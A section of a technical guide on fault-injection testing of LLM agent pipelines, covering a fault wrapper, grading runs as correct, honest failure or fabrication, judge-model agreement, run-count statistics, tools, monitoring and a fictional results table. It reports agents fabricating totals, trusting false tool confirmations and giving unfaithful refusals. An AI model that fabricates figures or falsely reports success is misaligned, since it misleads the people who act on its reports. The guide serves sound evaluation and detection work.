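It is better to choose which call fails than to leave it to chance. Kaynar and colleagues, for example, specify the tool and, if necessary, part of the request. If each call has a 17.5% chance of failing, no call fails in 56% of three-call runs (0.825³). In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, no fault occurred in 12.2% of the runs where faults were planned. Excluding those runs increases the measured drop in task completion from 60% to 67%.

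A small wrapper can inject most faults:

```
function call_with_fault(request, case):
    if request does not match case.target:
        return run_tool(request)
    case.calls = case.calls + 1
    if case.calls > case.failing_calls:
        return run_tool(request)
    log the case and the request
    result = null
    if case.reaches_tool:
        result = run_tool(request)
    return case.fault(result)
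```

`failing_calls` is 1 for a transient fault and unlimited for a persistent one. The `reaches_tool` setting matters most for writes, because the email goes out and only the confirmation is lost when it is on, whereas the email never goes out when it is off. The test should send to a test mailbox, not to the manager.

The wrapper belongs between the tool and the validator. If it came after the validator, the test would cover the agent but not the checks that protect it. Iannillo and colleagues also ran their injector with all faults switched off to make sure the injector itself did not affect the results.

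### Grading the results

As in the trial for choosing a model, the developer should count correct answers, fabrications and honest failures separately. It also helps to keep unfaithful refusals and runs with no answer out of the honest failure count.

Code can grade the sales report. A run is correct if the email gives the confirmed total and a fabrication if it gives any other figure as the total. The wrong figure may also reveal the cause, since the developer knows what the faulty tool returned. A total of $35,900 means the pipeline added up 80 orders, while $51,870 matches nothing and must come from the agent.

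Longer answers may need a judge model, and the developer has to find out how reliable it is. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two judges for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance agreement matters when one outcome dominates. If two judges each label 95% of runs as honest at random, they will agree on 90.5% of runs (0.95² + 0.05²), but their kappa will be 0.

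Kaynar and colleagues gave two judge models the same 216 runs and two grading tasks:

| Task | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Name the agent's behaviour, such as "retry loop" or "fabrication" | 67% | 0.58 |
| Compare the answer with the known correct one | 94% | 0.91 |

The second task had only three possible labels, which makes chance agreement more likely, but kappa allows for this. Comparing answers with a known truth is therefore much more consistent than naming behaviours. The 94% may overstate its accuracy, because both judges were Claude models and may share some errors.

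A judge also needs a description of what each tool can do. Without one, it may label a truthful answer such as "I can't look up refunds" as an unfaithful refusal. Sethi and colleagues' judge often made this mistake, and they warn that it can affect any evaluation that grades the reasons for a refusal. They dropped a second judge model because it never labelled a refusal unfaithful. Unfaithful refusals are rare enough for a person to check each one.

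Judges can also assume that an agent relied on a fault just because the run contains one. *SSCBench* compared judges' verdicts with those of human reviewers. One judge was given a description of the fault and had to decide whether the agent had relied on it. It was wrong in 16 of the 20 runs where the agent had not relied on the fault, and in 5 of the 32 runs without a fault. The sample that a person checks should therefore include runs in which the agent handled the fault well.

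The log should also record whether the agent saw evidence against a false value before using it. In one *SSCBench* test, an airline tool confirmed a change to a booking without making it. Agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. The unchanged booking appeared in the agent's context before it relied on the confirmation in 17 of those runs, only afterwards in 27, and never in 57. A better model might help in the 17 runs, but for the other 84, having the harness fetch the booking before the agent replies would be more reliable.

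Small differences in wording can change the result, so the test must use the exact prompts and tool messages used in production. When the researchers removed a cue to reread the booking, the number of runs in which agents relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115.

### How many runs are enough

A test without a single fabrication doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

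upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Independent runs, no fabrications | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With one fabrication in 300 runs, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The limit applies to the whole mix of faults in the test. If the 300 runs cover six faults equally, each fault has only 50 runs and an upper limit of 5.8%. The overall limit is also a rate per fault, not per day. If a fault occurs on 2% of days and leads to a fabrication 1% of the time, the manager gets a false report on about one day in 5,000.

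Repeated runs of the same case count for less, because they tend to end the same way. A rough correction is:

effective runs = total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of runs per case, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for runs that always match. With 30 past days, ten runs each and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs give about as much information as 55 independent runs, and the upper limit on the fabrication rate is 5.3% instead of 1%. ρ can't be estimated from a test that finds no fabrications, so running 300 different days once each is safer.

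Different questions can also be alike, for example when they concern the same domain. If Sethi and colleagues had treated their 688 questions as independent, their confidence interval would have been about 11.5% to 16.7% instead of 8% to 21%. About 115 independent questions would produce the wider interval.

Test cases also lose value when a developer keeps adjusting the prompt until they pass. To avoid this, Sethi and colleagues chose their status line using half of the domains and tested it on the other half.

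Repeated test runs matter most for steps where a model decides what to write. If the harness sends a fixed message without calling an agent whenever the orders are marked `FAILED`, repeating the same case tells you almost nothing new. A pipeline that leaves less to the agent therefore needs fewer test runs.

### Tools for injecting faults

Several ready-made tools can inject faults, but they cover different faults. MCP-Injector, by Iannillo and colleagues, works with any agent that uses MCP and needs no changes to the agent or its tools. Kaynar and colleagues published their test environment as RetryRealistic, and they also mention agent-chaos, a set of fault injectors that developers can combine.

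*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents on scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks. Code checks the final state of the system, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed booking, so the benchmark needs no judge model. It measures only success, so an agent that reports its failure scores the same as one that falsely claims to have succeeded. Agents seemed to do worst under rate limits, succeeding in 93.75% of runs compared with 98.75% under timeouts, but with 80 runs for each fault, that is a difference of only four runs.

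*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injects errors into agents and the messages between them. For example, it can replace a correct fact in an agent's output with a plausible false one, or delete a word such as "likely". This could test what happens when step 2 of the sales report passes on an invented total. In the paper's experiments, designs with feedback loops neutralized more than 40% of the faults that made one-way workflows collapse.

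Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing* documents a fault injector built into an agent framework. The injector can add a run without faults for comparison. It can also insert a confident claim of success before the agent's answer, which directly tests whether the harness checks the facts or relies on the wording. The score for how well an agent reports failures is 0.5 when no failure occurred, so developers need the judge's reasons as well as the number.

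| Tool | What it can simulate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Injector | Errors, wrong values, wrong data types, delays and missing responses | Cut-off results, missing rows and changed formats |
| RetryRealistic | Nine faults in real files, databases and a local web server, including partial data | Out-of-date data; tools outside its own set of eight |
| agent-chaos | Combinations of ready-made faults | An analysis of how agents fail |
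| ReliabilityBench | Timeouts, rate limits, and partial, out-of-date, empty or reformatted data | The difference between honest failure and fabrication |
| MAS-FIRE | Invented facts, lost memory, wrong tool choices and repeated messages | Failures of the tools themselves |
| Strands Agents | Timeouts, errors, and cut-off, missing or corrupted fields | Missing rows and out-of-date data |

MCP-Injector's default settings also produce few transient faults. Transient and intermittent faults together made up 9 of the 1,905 that fired in the experiment, so a developer who wants to test retries has to change the settings.

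Calls to the language model can fail too. The software blog tianpan.co (2026) puts their failure rate in production at 1% to 5%, but gives no source. AgentChaos, a different project from agent-chaos, offers 65 fault settings for these calls. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that records matching logs of runs with and without a fault, but developers have to compare the logs themselves.

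For a single pipeline such as the sales report, the short wrapper is probably the best choice. Only two of the tools in the table include partial data among their faults, and both come with their own tasks. A wrapper can remove 40 of the 120 orders from the real tool's response with one line of code.

### What to watch in production

A pipeline can't count the fabrications it fails to detect, so the best substitute is to check past reports against data that arrives later. Once a week, a program can recalculate the last seven totals from the confirmed accounts and compare them with the emails. Any email with a different total and no label is a false report, whatever caused the error.

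Other signals can reveal a problem sooner:

| Signal | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| More values marked `FAILED` | A tool is failing, or the validator is rejecting good data |
| No `FAILED` values for an unusually long time | A check has stopped running |
| More values marked `SUBSTITUTE` | The fallback has become the normal source |
| Missing status lines | A new model or prompt no longer follows the format |
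| Sharp rise in tokens per run | The agent keeps retrying |
| Sharp fall in tokens per run | The agent gives up early or has stopped calling a tool |
| Writes recorded as unknown | Someone has to check whether the action happened |

The advice on tokens comes from Strands Agents, which suggests comparing runs with and without faults. The same comparison works in production if the developer keeps a record of normal days. Some frameworks include the basic tools for this. The one by Srivastava and colleagues, for example, has structured logs that omit passwords and other secrets, tracing of each run, and alert rules.

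The developer should rerun the fault tests after every change to the model, the prompts or a tool, and also on a schedule, because a model provider or a database team may change something without telling anyone.

### A filled-in test for the sales report

Suppose the company tests its pipeline on 60 past days and runs each fault once per day. For the closed-shop row, the developer removes the day's new orders from a test copy of the data. A row passes if no run gives a false result and at least 57 of the 60 end correctly. The results below are fictional.

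| Fault | Way round | Right result | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Total | 60 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| None, shop closed | – | "No orders" | 41 | 19 | 0 | **Fail** |
| Timeout on the first call | Retry | Total | 60 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Timeout on every call | Backup file | Total | 59 | 1 | 0 | Pass |
| Timeout on every call | None | Honest failure | 0 | 60 | 0 | Pass |
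| Access denied | None | Honest failure | 0 | 60 | 0 | Pass |
| Empty list with a success status | None | Honest failure | 0 | 60 | 0 | Pass |
| A third of the orders missing | Backup file | Total | 60 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| A third of the orders missing, and the count is wrong too | None | Honest failure | 0 | 0 | 60 | **Fail** |
| Last week's orders | None | Honest failure | 0 | 60 | 0 | Pass |
| Email sent, confirmation lost | Idempotency key | One email | 60 | 0 | 0 | Pass |

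In the row with 60 fabrications, the orders and the expected count came from the same outdated copy of the database, so they matched and the validator accepted them.

The closed-shop row failed for the opposite reason, because the validator rejected a correct empty result on 19 of the days. The validator confirms an empty result by checking that the payment system also shows no payments, but on those days customers had paid old invoices.

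The developer can fix both problems by taking the expected count from a separate record of new orders, such as the checkout system's log. The next test should repeat every row, preferably with 60 different days, because a new check can also reject good data.
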